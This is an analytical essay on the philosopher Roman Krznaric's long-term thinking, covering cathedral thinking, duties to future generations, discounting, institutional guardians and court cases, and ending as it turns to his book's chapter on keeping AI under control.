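# Roman Krznaric on Long-Term Thinking, Future Generations and Being a Good Ancestor

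## The Good Ancestor and the idea of cathedral thinking

Roman Krznaric is an Australian-born social philosopher who writes about how societies might plan for people not yet born. Penguin's page for *The Good Ancestor* says he grew up in Sydney and Hong Kong, studied at Oxford, London and Essex, and took a doctorate in political sociology. He taught democratic governance in the 1990s, but he told Darmody in *A Conversation with Roman Krznaric* that it had "never once occurred" to him in those years that democracies disenfranchise future generations. He then left academic life, wrote books for general readers, including *Empathy* (2014) and *Carpe Diem Regained* (2017), and founded the Empathy Museum, where visitors can try on refugees' discarded shoes. He is a research fellow of the Long Now Foundation, a Californian organisation that promotes very long-term thinking, and a member of the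 Club of Rome, the group behind the 1972 report *The Limits to Growth*.

*The Good Ancestor: How to Think Long Term in a Short-Term World* (2020) grew out of an omission in Krznaric's earlier book *Empathy*. He told the podcast Two Pages with MBS (2021) that he had left out empathy with future people because he found it almost too difficult. He took the new book's question from Jonas Salk, who developed the first polio vaccine and asked in a 1977 speech, "Are we being good ancestors?" A good ancestor is someone whom later generations would have reason to thank. The obstacle is short-termism, the tendency of people and institutions to give too little weight to effects that come years or generations later. Krznaric charges that wealthy societies have "colonised the future" and dump their problems there.

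Three terms from related debates are relevant to Krznaric's work. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with given resources. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, and philosophers developed it within effective altruism. Krznaric instead came to long-term thinking through empathy, ecology and the history of social movements.

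### Marshmallows, acorns and the tug of war for time

Krznaric attributes short-term thinking partly to the human brain. He calls the circuitry that seeks immediate reward the "marshmallow brain", after a 1960s experiment in which researchers gave children a marshmallow and promised a second if they could leave the first alone for fifteen minutes. In The Investor's Podcast's *Being a Good Ancestor and Thinking Long-Term* (2020), he said about two thirds could not. He contrasts this with the "acorn brain", a capacity for planning that he places in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. In The Irish Times' *Your ‘marshmallow brain’ vs your ‘acorn brain’*, he said the marshmallow brain is about 80 million years old and the acorn brain only two million. The labels are memorable but explain little, because the experiment tested whether children could wait fifteen minutes, and a person can do that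 without ever thinking about the next century.

Culture matters at least as much in his account. Krznaric, in *Six Ways to Think Long-Term*, describes a tug of war between six drivers of short-termism and six ways to think long. Logan (2022), in *Book review*, sets out the pairs:

| Driver of short-termism | Way to think long | What it asks of people |
|---|---|---|
| Tyranny of the clock: ever finer timekeeping since the Middle Ages | Deep-time humility | See human history as a sliver of cosmic time |
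| Perpetual progress: the pursuit of endless economic growth | Transcendent goal | Agree on an ultimate aim, for Krznaric a life within the planet's limits |
| Digital distraction: technology's hold on attention | Legacy mindset | Aim for the good opinion of strangers in the future |
| Political presentism: a fixation on the next election | Intergenerational justice | Ask what people alive now owe to later generations |
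| Speculative capitalism: boom-and-bust markets | Cathedral thinking | Plan projects that reach beyond a human lifetime |
| Networked uncertainty: global risks that spread by contagion | Holistic forecasting | Sketch several long-run paths for civilisation |

The drivers and remedies are less closely matched than a table makes them look. It is hard to see why a wish to be remembered well should be the remedy for phones in particular. The case for the drivers also rests largely on coincidence in time. Krznaric notes that clocks had minute hands by 1700 and second hands by 1800, yet the Victorian sewers he admires came some sixty years after the second hand. His evidence on finance is more direct. He told The Investor's Podcast that the average time investors hold a share fell from about five years to about three months in three decades.

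Krznaric also has to show that people can plan far ahead, and he starts with evolution. He said in FUTURES Podcast's *Cultivating Long Term Thinking w/ Roman Krznaric* that a chimpanzee will strip a branch to fish for termites but will never make a dozen such tools and set them aside for next week. van Marle (2022), in *Reflections on The Good Ancestor*, lists the four ancestral sources to which Krznaric attributes human foresight: wayfinding, social cooperation, innovation in tools, and the "grandmother effect", in which children survive better when their grandmothers help to raise them. This evidence supports planning across seasons and caring about grandchildren, but it doesn't show that people can plan across centuries. The book also says that for most people the future "goes dark" after 15 to 20 years, in a line Sivers copied into his reading notes, *The Good Ancestor*.

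Krznaric finds more direct evidence in figures on wills. He told the journalist Huw Morris that about 6% of people in the UK leave money to charity when they die. The share rises to 12% if someone asks them to, and to 17% if they are asked whether there is a cause they feel passionate about. So people do care about what happens after their deaths, and a prompt can get them to act on it. But a bequest costs the giver nothing while alive, and Krznaric concedes that nudges of this sort do not transform societies. He therefore relies mostly on historical examples of people who started things they could not expect to finish.

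### What counts as cathedral thinking

Krznaric acknowledges that he did not coin the phrase "cathedral thinking", which the climate activist Greta Thunberg had already used in calling for action on the climate crisis. He defines it as "envisaging and embarking on projects with time horizons stretching decades and even centuries" ahead, as medieval builders did, knowing they were unlikely to see the work finished. He also proposes a hundred years as the minimum for "long-term" thinking, because a century is about the length of a long human life, and planners can influence but not enjoy what lies beyond it. King's *Aspiring vision* quotes a dictionary definition which adds that such projects exist for the sake of future generations. At its core, cathedral thinking means knowingly starting a project whose completion or benefits lie beyond one's own lifetime.

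That definition requires intention, which excludes many things that look similar. The Uffington White Horse, a chalk figure on an English hillside, has survived for about 3,000 years because villagers have kept weeding it and hammering in fresh chalk, work that Krznaric now joins. Its Bronze Age makers need not have been thinking of the 21st century, since upkeep can make a thing last one summer at a time. Slowness is not evidence of foresight either, because a project may take centuries simply for lack of money. A project built quickly can still qualify. The Step Pyramid at Saqqara, which Krznaric includes in his list of long-term plans, took 18 years to build, but its purpose was to let King Djoser be reborn for ever.

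Krznaric does not always keep to his own definition. One of his examples for business audiences is DONG, the former Danish state oil and gas company, which set out in about 2008 to go from 85% fossil fuels and 15% renewables to the reverse within thirty years. It did so in ten, and renamed itself Ørsted in 2017. In Two Pages with MBS, he counted the plan as cathedral thinking because the people who made it might not see it through within their careers. That is a much looser test than looking beyond a lifetime, and the plan's thirty years fall well short of a hundred.

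### Ulm Minster

Krznaric's standard example of cathedral thinking is Ulm Minster, a church in southwest Germany with a 161.5-metre steeple. The mayor laid the foundation stone in June 1377, and the builders finished in May 1890, 513 years later. The townspeople paid for it themselves, and Krznaric likes to call it the world's longest crowdfunding project.

They had pressing reasons to build. Their old parish church stood outside the town walls, which had caused them much trouble when Emperor Charles IV besieged Ulm, and it was subordinate to Reichenau monastery. They wanted an independent church inside the walls and had one within a generation, consecrated in 1405, 28 years after the first stone was laid. They originally planned a hall church with aisles almost as high as the nave. A later master builder, Ulrich Ensingen, brought the plan for a record-breaking spire in 1392. Another master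 builder changed the design again after 1477, and the weight of the vaults then threatened the whole structure. The town turned Protestant in 1530–31, its trade declined, and work stopped in 1543 with the steeple at about 100 metres, not resuming until 1844.

The famous five centuries therefore consist of roughly 212 years of building and 301 years of interruption. Nothing suggests that anyone in 1377 was planning for 1890. The first planners were citizens who wanted a church for themselves and their children, and they were prompted by war and a quarrel over control. Ensingen did show cathedral thinking, since he can hardly have expected to see his 150-metre spire finished, but the length of the project is poor evidence for it. Ulm better illustrates that later generations may be tempted to complete an unfinished building in their own way, as the 19th-century builders did when they made the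 steeple about ten metres taller than the medieval plan.

### London's sewers

Londoners in the 1850s drank from the river that carried their sewage. Cholera killed over 14,000 of them in 1848 and 10,000 more in 1854, according to a passage from the book that readers copied into Goodreads' *The Good Ancestor Quotes*. The authorities did almost nothing, which Krznaric blames on a lack of funds, the belief that cholera travelled through the air, and pressure from private water companies that insisted their water was pure. The government finally acted in the hot summer of 1858, when the smell of the Thames, known as the "Great Stink", drove members of Parliament from their committee rooms with cloths over their faces.

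Work began in January 1859 under Joseph Bazalgette, chief engineer of the Metropolitan Board of Works. The historian Stephen Halliday (2019) counts 82 miles of new intercepting sewers, which caught the waste before it reached the central Thames, 165 miles of reconstructed main sewers, 1,100 miles of new street sewers and 318 million bricks. The southern works opened in 1865 and the northern ones in 1868. Krznaric says construction took 18 years, while Halliday (1997), in *Sir Joseph Bazalgette and the Main Drainage of London*, dates it from 1859 to 1874. By either account, it was finished before Bazalgette died in 1891.

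Krznaric cites the sewers for their spare capacity. He writes that Bazalgette made the tunnels twice as large as London needed at the time and chose the finest materials. The Institution of Civil Engineers' *London sewer system* says that he based his calculations on the capital's densest population and gave everyone a generous allowance. According to the Museum of London's *How Bazalgette built London's first super-sewer*, the finished system could carry 2 billion litres a day, and by 1891 inner London had 5.5 million people, more than twice as many as when he designed it. The tunnels are still in use. Krznaric concludes that a good long-term plan has room to adapt, and suggests "sewer thinking" as an alternative name for cathedral thinking.

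Bazalgette planned mostly for the living. His *On the Main Drainage of London* (1865) opens with the "health and comfort" of people in cities, and the politicians who paid for the works wanted the smell gone. Later Londoners benefited because he included a safety margin. Judged by population alone, the city had grown enough to fill a doubled capacity within about forty years, so the margin is evidence of foresight over decades. The tunnels have lasted more than a century beyond that partly because of Portland cement, which hardens in water. Bazalgette also mistakenly believed that waste gave off disease-bearing air. As the design magazine Icon explains, he designed the system to flush waste away before this could happen, and it discharged the sewage untreated into the river downstream. The sewers still worked, and Halliday lists 1892 as the year of an epidemic that did not happen. Cholera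 had struck Whitechapel in 1866, before the northern works opened.

Parliament acted when a stench filled its own building, having failed to act after some 24,000 deaths. Krznaric makes this his main lesson. Long-term planning "has frequently emerged from moments of crisis", he writes in a line quoted by the architects' magazine RIBA Journal, especially when the crisis affects people with power. Crisis is also part of his later model of social change, the disruption nexus. His reading of 1858 is persuasive but awkward for a book about changing how people think, because the MPs had not begun to think further ahead. They had a short-term problem and an engineer whose solution did more than the problem required. Krznaric worries that climate change, because it is gradual, may never give the powerful a comparable jolt.

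### Survivors, tyrants and consent

Ulm and London are also a biased sample, because they are famous for having succeeded. A visitor to Ulm in 1800 would have found a steeple that had not grown for two and a half centuries, and might have concluded that its builders had attempted too much. Such examples show that people sometimes build for later generations, but we would need to count the failures too to know how often such plans succeed, or whether the same money would have done more good sooner.

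Newer projects cannot fill the gap, because they have not had time to fail. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which opened in the Norwegian Arctic in 2008, holds over a million seeds in a rock bunker meant to last a thousand years. The Long Now Foundation's clock, inside a mountain in Texas, is meant to keep time for ten thousand years. Both are cathedral thinking in the strict sense, and nobody alive today will learn whether they worked. Even finishing a project can take generations. In *Cathedral Projects*, Heffernan reports that the exterior of Barcelona's Sagrada Família, another of Krznaric's examples, was completed only in 2026, after 144 years, and finds the building garish.

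Krznaric himself raises the objection that long-term plans can serve bad ends. Hitler hoped for a thousand-year Reich, North Korea's rulers have handed power down through their family, and Gus Levy, a former head of Goldman Sachs, boasted that his bank was "long-term greedy". Krznaric's list of long-term plans on Goodreads includes the Soviet Five-Year Plans and China's One Child Policy alongside the green city of Freiburg. He answers that cathedral thinking is not enough alone, and needs intergenerational justice and a transcendent goal to guide it. That is a fair answer, but it makes cathedral thinking a morally neutral skill, as useful to a dynasty as to a health service, and the moral case then depends entirely on the ideas that guide it.

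Even a well-meant plan binds people who were not there to object. The One Child Policy, which ran from 1979 to 2015, limited the families of people who were infants when it began. Krznaric accepts that long-term planning is dangerous when rulers impose it from above in a "linear, dictatorial fashion", and his remedy is flexibility. He borrows from Stewart Brand's book *How Buildings Learn* the idea that the longest-lived buildings are those that later users can alter. His two best cases meet this standard fairly well. The people of Ulm could stop building, change their religion and keep the church, and an oversized pipe gives later generations more options than one sized only for current needs. But planners are the ones who grant this flexibility, and it does not settle who should have a say in the original plan.

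Green (2020) pressed this point in *How to be a Good Ancestor*, a review for Oxfam's blog. He called the book significant, but asked who the "we" is in Krznaric's sentences about redesigning political and economic systems. It sounded to him like a green technocrat suddenly put in charge. He asked what happens when such people disagree about the best way to be a good ancestor, and how environmentalists' admiration for Chinese long-termism fits with their concern for human rights. Krznaric has a partial answer in the sewers, which he presents as proof that democracies can plan for the long run, though most Londoners had no vote in 1858. Green also wanted to know how the countries that already combine democracy with long-term planning got there, and thought Krznaric had passed over their messy compromises in favour of small, clean experiments such as citizens' assemblies.

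Other reviewers were mostly warmer. RIBA Journal's reviewer found the book brilliant and essential for architects, and welcomed its bluntness. The Resilience reviewer (*The Good Ancestor*, 2021) ranked it among the best kind of book, the kind that inspires action, but doubted that anyone would agree with all of it. The legal scholar van Marle valued the book's questions but wrote that it reads too much like a manual, which undercuts its call for serious conceptual work. She wanted more acceptance of finitude and failure, and more attention to modest, everyday action. Sivers, who had ordered the book for its title alone, gave it two out of ten and complained of having to dig for the ideas among obvious sentences.

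Krznaric's argument has changed little since then. In his July 2025 talk *How Can We Be Good Ancestors?* at the food-world symposium MAD7, Krznaric (2025) again drew on cathedral builders, Victorian engineers and Indigenous traditions, and asked his audience to think beyond the next quarter, the next election and even the next generation. He also described giving his ballot in a UK election to his children, because the result would affect their futures far more than his. The idea was already in the book, where Green had read that Krznaric and his partner, the economist Kate Raworth, took voting instructions from their 11-year-old twins. Green wondered what would happen if the twins answered "UKIP", the right-wing party that campaigned to leave the European Union.

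## What we owe future people, and who could speak for them

Unlike Krznaric's twins, people born in 2120 cannot tell him how to vote, and he argues that rich democracies take advantage of their absence.

### The colonised future

In *Future generations deserve good ancestors. Will you be one?*, Krznaric (2020) compares this with the British colonisation of Australia. The colonisers relied on a doctrine now known as *terra nullius*, "nobody's land", and treated the continent as if nobody living there had a claim to it. Wealthy countries, he says, now follow a doctrine of *tempus nullius*, "nobody's time", and leave ecological damage, technological risk and nuclear waste in a future they imagine to be empty. The article *We urgently need "a politics for future generations"* quotes an earlier wording that also listed public debt, a weak example because future people will inherit many of the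 bonds along with the debt.

The comparison is right that future people are powerless, and if anything understates it. Indigenous Australians fought the settlers and later went to court, and in 1992 the High Court of Australia rejected *terra nullius*. People born in 2200 can't fight us or take us to court. But Indigenous Australians already lived on the land that the British took, whereas future people have nothing yet to lose. Colonisers could also have stayed at home, while every generation has to act before the next one arrives. And each generation leaves later ones benefits as well as waste. In passages that Sivers copied out, Krznaric himself lists roads, sewers, cures for disease and the vote.

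A trustee who overspends an estate before the heirs come of age would be a closer parallel, because the trustee wrongs the heirs without conquering them.

Krznaric also says that democracies disenfranchise future generations as they once did slaves and women. Unlike slaves and women, people who don't yet exist can't be given the vote, so they will always need someone to speak for them. He sometimes blurs this difference. In Ouishare's *Think long term, act short term*, when asked to explain the metaphor, he turned to Brexit, which most voters over 65 supported. But the young people on the other side of that vote were already alive, and a lower voting age would have let some of them vote.

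### Four arguments for duties to the unborn

The *Arrow* comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). An archer shoots into a distant wood and wounds a stranger. The archer should have known that somebody might be there, so the shot was negligent, and neither the distance nor the victim's anonymity excuses it. Parfit adds that distance in time is no better an excuse than distance in space. Krznaric's own example is a bomb on a train, which is equally wrong to plant whether the timer runs for ten minutes or ten years. The Arrow is the most secure of Krznaric's arguments because it only extends a rule that most people already accept. A planner may still give a harm less weight because it may never happen. The argument also covers only our duty not to harm later people, not how much we must do to help them.

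The *Scales* puts everyone alive on one side and everyone yet to be born on the other. If each person's wellbeing counts equally, and far more people will live later than live now, then future people's interests together far outweigh those of people alive today. Krznaric assumes 135 million births a year for 50,000 years, which gives 6.75 trillion future people, about 865 times the 7.8 billion alive when he wrote.

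The multiplication is correct, but the total depends on births holding steady for 50,000 years. Krznaric states that condition and rules out a "dramatic fall" in the birth rate, but a slow decline would also greatly reduce the total. If births fell by just 0.1% a year, all future births would come to about 135 billion, a fiftieth of his total, though still more than the number of people alive today. But we can't infer from the number of future people how much our actions now will affect them, and longtermists have gone much further than he has in drawing conclusions from adding up their lives.

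Shortform's *1-Page PDF Summary of The Good Ancestor* describes the *Blindfold*, which does not appear in the 2020 essay. The idea adapts the "veil of ignorance" of the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that fair rules are the ones people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Krznaric adds that they should not know their generation either. When someone is born is as much a matter of luck as whether they are born rich, and nobody who might belong to the last generation would let the first use everything up.

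Rawls considered this case in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and concluded that each generation must save enough to establish and preserve just institutions, but that once these are secure it need not keep making its successors richer. So the Blindfold supports a duty to leave enough, but Krznaric's ecological goals need further argument. It is also unclear who wears the blindfold. The rules affect how many people will ever be born, so the list of choosers depends on what they choose.

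Krznaric uses the *Baton* to extend the Golden Rule across generations, arguing that we should treat our successors as we wish our predecessors had treated us. We would rather not have inherited colonial racism or an economy that runs on fossil fuels, so we have no grounds for passing on similar harms. The rule also covers benefits. In a story from the Talmud, a man plants a carob tree whose fruit he won't live to eat, because his ancestors planted for him. This is a good answer to anyone who asks what posterity has ever done for us, since we can repay what we owe our ancestors by providing for our descendants. The rule is less clear about mixed legacies, because people who regret the use of coal may not want to give up the hospitals and schools that came with it.

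### Choices that change who is born

Parfit's book also contains the most serious objection to the argument that Krznaric takes from it. Each of us grew from one particular egg and sperm, and if our parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. Large policies change where people live, whom they meet and when they have children. So after a century or two, a society that ran down its resources will contain none of the people who would have lived if it had conserved them. If its members are poor but have lives worth living, the policy has not made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

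The non-identity problem weakens the Arrow, because the archer's victim was going to exist whether or not anyone shot. It also works against the Baton, because hardly anyone alive today would have been born if the Victorians had left the coal in the ground, so it is hard to complain on our own behalf that they burned it. Krznaric's essay borrows the arrow without mentioning this problem.

Parfit himself argued that a choice can be bad without being bad for any particular person. If the same number of people will live either way, he argued, it is worse if those who do live are worse off than those who would have lived. This principle explains what is wrong with depleting resources, but it doesn't cover choices that also change how many people there are. Other philosophers argue that everyone has a right to certain minimum conditions, such as safe water, and that creating people in conditions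 that deny them this right wrongs them even if they are glad to be alive. Parfit answered that people glad to be alive might well waive the right.

A more practical reply is that many of the people at risk have already been born. A child born in 2020 may live to 2110, and pollution can harm that child in the ordinary way. That lifespan covers most of the hundred years that Krznaric sets as the minimum for long-term thinking, but the reply applies to almost none of the 6.75 trillion future people.

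Krznaric could draw another reply from *whakapapa*, the Māori idea of genealogy as a chain that joins the dead, the living and the unborn. He uses it to help people feel connected to the future. But if we owe something to the chain itself, it doesn't matter which individuals turn out to belong to it. A difficulty with this reply is that people tend to care most about their own chain.

Parfit's reply seems the best of these, and it leaves the duty to later people largely intact. The language of colonisation is harder to defend, because colonisation requires particular victims.

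### How much less should later harm count?

None of this settles how much people now should give up for future generations. Krznaric himself asks why the unborn should compete with the 150 million children at risk of dying from causes linked to malnutrition. He answers that today's children belong to the future too, and that cutting pollution helps both groups. It often does, but a health ministry with a fixed budget will still have to choose between them.

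Governments make such choices by discounting, which gives a cost or benefit less weight the later it occurs. They divide the amount by (1 + *r*)*ᵗ*, where *r* is the yearly rate and *t* the number of years. At a constant 3.5%, £1,000 of damage in 100 years counts as about £32 today. Krznaric calls the practice "almost a pure expression of the colonisation of the future", and says benefits more than about 50 years away become negligible.

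The United Kingdom's rules have been milder than that. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the guidance in force in February 2026, set a discount rate of 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3% up to year 75 and 2.5% up to year 125. A benefit 50 years away kept about a fifth of its value, or about half if it was a health benefit.

| Method | What £1,000 of damage in 100 years counts as today |
|---|---|
| Constant 3.5% | £32 |
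| UK schedule, February 2026 | £51 |
| Same schedule without impatience | £77 |
| Schedule recommended in June 2026 | £78 |
| Recommended schedule for "social insurance", such as pandemic preparedness | £339 |

Krznaric quotes the mathematician Frank Ramsey, who in 1928 called it "ethically indefensible" to discount the welfare of future generations. Ramsey's target was narrower than Krznaric's, because he condemned only discounting for impatience. Of the Treasury's 3.5% discount rate, two percentage points reflect an expectation that people will be richer, so an extra pound will matter less to them. One point covers the risk of catastrophe, and only the remaining half point is for impatience. The economist Calvin Jones attacks that half point in the University of Birmingham's *Cheapening Tomorrow?*, and the Treasury's own guidance cites the Stern Review's view that it is indefensible where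 a project causes large and irreversible losses to later people. The two points for growth depend on a forecast, and if climate change leaves later generations poorer, that part of the rate should become negative.

In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommended cutting the starting discount rate to 3%, though for different reasons than Krznaric's. They left the part of the rate that reflects impatience at half a percentage point, and most of the cut comes from a new allowance for rare economic disasters. They also advised departments to publish the undiscounted effects of very long projects, year by year, so that people can debate fairness between generations separately. The government confirmed the 3% rate in its autumn 2026 Budget and accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full, according to the University of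 York (2026).

Krznaric would rather replace this calculation with a lesson from nature, where species last by taking care of the place that will sustain their offspring. That is an attractive goal, but a ministry can't use it to choose between the hospital and the tidal power station. The ministry also can't simply set the discount rate at zero, because a saving of £1 a year for ever would then justify any finite cost today.

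### Can democracies do it?

Krznaric argues that although elected governments serve future people badly, autocracies do no better. He draws on the Intergenerational Solidarity Index, devised by the researcher Jamie McQuilkin, which scores 122 countries on ten environmental, social and economic measures, including carbon footprint, forest loss, child mortality and net savings. Krznaric compared the scores with a standard index of liberal democracy and found that 21 of the 25 highest-scoring countries were democracies and 21 of the 25 lowest-scoring were autocracies.

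That is good evidence against the idea that dictators generally plan better for the future, but poor evidence that democracy causes foresight. Wealth helps to keep children alive and may help to keep democracies stable, so it could produce much of the pattern by itself. The choice of measures also matters, because oil states tend to have large carbon footprints and most of them are autocracies. A stronger test would be to follow countries over time and see whether their scores rose after they became democratic.

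### Guardians

Krznaric wants democracies to appoint people to speak for those who have no vote. Finland's parliament set up a Committee for the Future in 1993. His favourite example is Wales, where a 2015 law requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions and created a Future Generations Commissioner to hold them to it. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, could review their conduct and make recommendations, but could not compel anyone. Shortform quotes her as saying she could "expose and embarrass". Howe opposed a motorway around Newport that the Welsh government cancelled in 2019. The first minister gave both cost and the environment as reasons, so it is uncertain how much her opposition contributed.

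Offices with stronger powers to protect future generations have not lasted as long. Israel's parliament created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 and let it demand information and comment on bills, which in practice allowed it to delay them. Members came to resent the cost and the interference, so they appointed no successor when the first commissioner's term ended in 2006, and later repealed the law. Hungary elected a separate ombudsman for future generations in 2008, but its new constitution merged the country's ombudsmen into a single office from 2012 and reduced this one to a deputy with fewer powers. The merger affected other ombudsmen too, so it was not simply a reprisal.

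A government has a reason to remove a guardian who can obstruct it, and it usually has the votes to do so. The Welsh office, which has weaker powers, has survived. Derek Walker took over in 2023 and published the office's second five-yearly report in 2025.

International bodies have been following the Welsh model rather than the Israeli one. In September 2024, the European politics podcast EU Scream (2024) predicted that the European Union would create a portfolio for intergenerational fairness and that the United Nations would appoint an envoy for future generations. Glenn Micallef took on the EU portfolio that December, along with youth, culture and sport. UN member states adopted a non-binding Declaration on Future Generations.

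### Assemblies and imaginary residents

A single guardian may also be captured by an interest group, or be wrong about what later people will want. Krznaric therefore puts more hope in citizens' assemblies, where randomly chosen members of the public hear evidence and make recommendations. He cites Ireland's assemblies on abortion and climate change. The abortion assembly led to a referendum and a change in the law, which shows that ordinary citizens can advance an issue that politicians have avoided. But it is little evidence of foresight, since abortion was not a long-term planning problem.

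Krznaric addressed a later Irish assembly, on biodiversity loss, in September 2022. His slides quoted the Onondaga chief Oren Lyons on judging each decision by its effect on the seventh generation to come. The assembly then recommended a referendum on protecting nature in the constitution, but the government had not held one by the end of 2025.

Japan's Future Design movement, founded by the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo, asks some participants to speak as future residents. In 2015 researchers brought together about twenty residents of Yahaba, a small town in northern Japan, to draft a plan for 2060. Two groups spoke as themselves, while two others imagined living in the town in 2060 and argued for its residents at that time. The groups worked separately, and then each present-day group negotiated a joint plan with a future one. Keishiro Hara and colleagues reported in 2019 that the present-day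 groups had concentrated on current needs, while the imaginary future residents had proposed more ambitious, longer-range measures. More than half of the measures in the agreed plans came from the future groups.

Earth4All, an initiative the Club of Rome helped start, has published Krznaric's claim that the "2060 residents" systematically think further ahead and make more radical decisions. He adds that Kyoto, the technology company Fujitsu and Japan's finance ministry have used the method. The Yahaba result is encouraging because the imaginary residents had to win over neighbours without that role. But the organisers had told them to speak for 2060, so it is unsurprising that they did. Twenty people in one town can't show that the effect is general, and nobody will know before 2060 whether the people living there then like the plan.

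### Rights and courts

Governments would find legal rights harder to ignore, and in 2020 Krznaric pointed to *Juliana v. United States*, a lawsuit by the American group Our Children's Trust. The plaintiffs were 21 young people and "future generations", whose guardian was the climate scientist James Hansen. Appeal judges held that courts could not grant what the plaintiffs asked for, and the US Supreme Court ended the case in March 2025 by declining to hear it. The same group won in Montana in December 2024, when the state's highest court ruled for young residents who relied on a constitutional right to a healthful environment. Both cases had living plaintiffs, and the non-identity problem never arose.

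At least one court judgment cites *The Good Ancestor*, though admirers sometimes go further and say that courts have relied on it. In 2018 the government of Punjab, in Pakistan, banned new and larger cement plants from 979 square kilometres in and around the Salt Range. A company that wanted to expand its plant there challenged the ban, and the Supreme Court rejected the challenge in April 2021. In *D. G. Khan Cement Company Ltd. Versus Government of Punjab*, Shah (2021) wrote that the court's decisions "also adjudicate upon the rights of the future generations of this country". He asked how those generations would look back on us, citing Krznaric's book in a footnote and his TED talk a few lines later. He also wrote of the need to "decolonize" future generations from climate change.

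Shah upheld the ban on other grounds. He found that a 1963 ordinance allowed the province to impose it, and that an expert study gave it a rational basis. The study found that the water table had dropped by an average of 64 feet and shallow wells had run dry in an area where nearly 124,000 people lived. He also applied the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying action when serious damage threatens. Krznaric appears only in the paragraph before the ruling, and the company would have lost without him. Still, the judgment took the unborn into account, which is more than most courts have done. Shah resigned in November 2025 in protest at a constitutional amendment that moved constitutional cases from the Supreme Court to a new court.

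## Technological and existential risk, including artificial intelligence

Most of the court cases and institutions that Krznaric admires deal with damage to land, water and the climate, and *The Good Ancestor* has the same emphasis. The book mentions technological danger mainly in lists. Early on, he names autonomous weapons that people might be unable to control, engineered pandemics and nanotechnology. *Where can we find hope in history?* and earlier blog posts list artificial intelligence (AI), other new technologies and the next pandemic beside the climate crisis. He gave Caspar Henderson much the same list in an interview about the book, adding wealth inequality. But he offers no worked example, comparable to the London sewers, of what planning a century ahead for a dangerous invention would involve.

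The imbalance also affects Krznaric's evidence, because the Intergenerational Solidarity Index doesn't measure how carefully a country handles dangerous technology. A country whose laboratories engineer pathogens could therefore score near the top.

### Three paths and five goals

Krznaric thinks about the distant future using holistic forecasting, which means sketching several broad paths for a whole civilisation instead of predicting events. He starts from the S-curve, a pattern in which growth begins slowly, speeds up and then flattens as it meets limits. He thinks industrial civilisation is nearing the top of such a curve and describes three ways it could go next. In *Breakdown*, societies carry on as usual until ecological and economic crises overwhelm them. In *Reform*, governments respond to each crisis but leave the underlying system alone, which only postpones the collapse. In *Transformation*,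 people change their values and institutions deeply enough to avoid it.

This is a reasonable way to think about climate change, where the outcome depends on how societies respond to limits over decades. It is less useful for technological risk. An engineered pandemic could strike a society on any of the three paths, including one that had already given up fossil fuels. *Breakdown* is also too broad a category, because it covers both a collapse from which survivors could rebuild and human extinction.

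Krznaric's "transcendent goal" is meant to settle where a civilisation should go, while forecasting shows where it might go. He compares five candidates. *Perpetual Progress* means continuing to pursue material growth, and *Utopian Dream* means building an ideal society on political or religious principles. *Survival Mode* means preparing people to live through a collapse. *Techno Liberation* means using technology to escape, above all by settling other planets. Krznaric chooses *One-Planet Thriving*, which means meeting the needs of present and future people within the limits of the living world. It is close to Kate Raworth's "doughnut economics".

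Krznaric rejects escape to Mars mainly because the Earth is the only planet we know can sustain us, and we have not yet learned to live on it without wrecking it. He says a mountaineer puts the base camp in order before trying for a dangerous summit. This is a good argument about priorities, and it leaves Mars open for later. But it treats technology as an escape route and has little bearing on technology as a source of danger, since someone who accepted it and gave up on Mars could still build a machine that nobody could control.

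Krznaric is equally sceptical that technology will rescue humanity on Earth. In a later book he calls reliance on "miracle technologies" to solve the climate crisis a "dangerous fantasy", and he expects carbon capture to be only part of any solution. In *It is very difficult to build collective movements without direct, face-to-face contact* (2026), an interview with the Catalan newspaper Ara, he likewise said that we can't wait for AI to take care of inequality.

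### *History for Tomorrow*

In *History for Tomorrow* (2024), Krznaric takes ten challenges from research on civilisational collapse and existential risk, and asks what we can learn about each from the last thousand years. The challenges include fossil fuels, water shortages, genetic engineering and threats to democracy. AI has its own 28-page chapter, "Keeping the Machines Under Control".

Krznaric expects the complaint that anyone can find a historical example for anything, and answers that "cherries are for picking" so long as the author is open about how. He described his rules to Roell in *The best books on The Lessons of History*. He looked for episodes that bore on one of the ten challenges, preferred those that offered inspiration as well as warning, and favoured change "from below" over change by leaders. This openness lets readers see the bias but does not remove it, because a book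 built on cases where ordinary people organised and won will make organising seem to work.

The rules matter especially for existential risk, because they steer Krznaric away from some of the most relevant history. He opens his book with the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. President Kennedy had been reading *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's account of how leaders blundered into the First World War, and Krznaric credits it with helping Kennedy resist advisers who wanted to invade Cuba. This is a good example of learning from history, but it is about a president and a handful of officials deliberating mostly in secret, which is the kind of history Krznaric says he wants to get away from.

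Reviewers mostly liked the book. Krznaric quotes many of them on his website, including *Byline Times*, which called it a "wonderful grab-bag of inspiring ideas and stories". The historian Peter McPhee wrote the most useful review, *Does History Have Lessons for the Future?* He found the breadth of research startling and most of the examples convincing, but thought many were highly selective. For instance, Krznaric attributes Finland's equality to women's strong part in politics and leaves out its forests and minerals. McPhee also noticed that Krznaric praises the conclusions of an Irish citizens' assembly he had helped to brief, and says little about assemblies that reached the "wrong" answer. McPhee names AI among the book's subjects but does not assess that chapter.

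### AI and the Amsterdam stock exchange

Krznaric told Roell that the historian John Tosh had persuaded him that an analogy must take account of differences as well as similarities. Nothing in the past was exactly like AI, so for his AI chapter he looked for something that shared one of its dangers, asking, "Have we ever created large-scale systems which could potentially get out of control?" He chose the financial capitalism of the Netherlands in the early 17th century, with its stock exchange, public companies and marine insurance. People had made this system, he said, and it "very quickly got out of control" in a series of crashes. If the comparison holds, the long effort to restrain capitalism may show what it would take to restrain AI.

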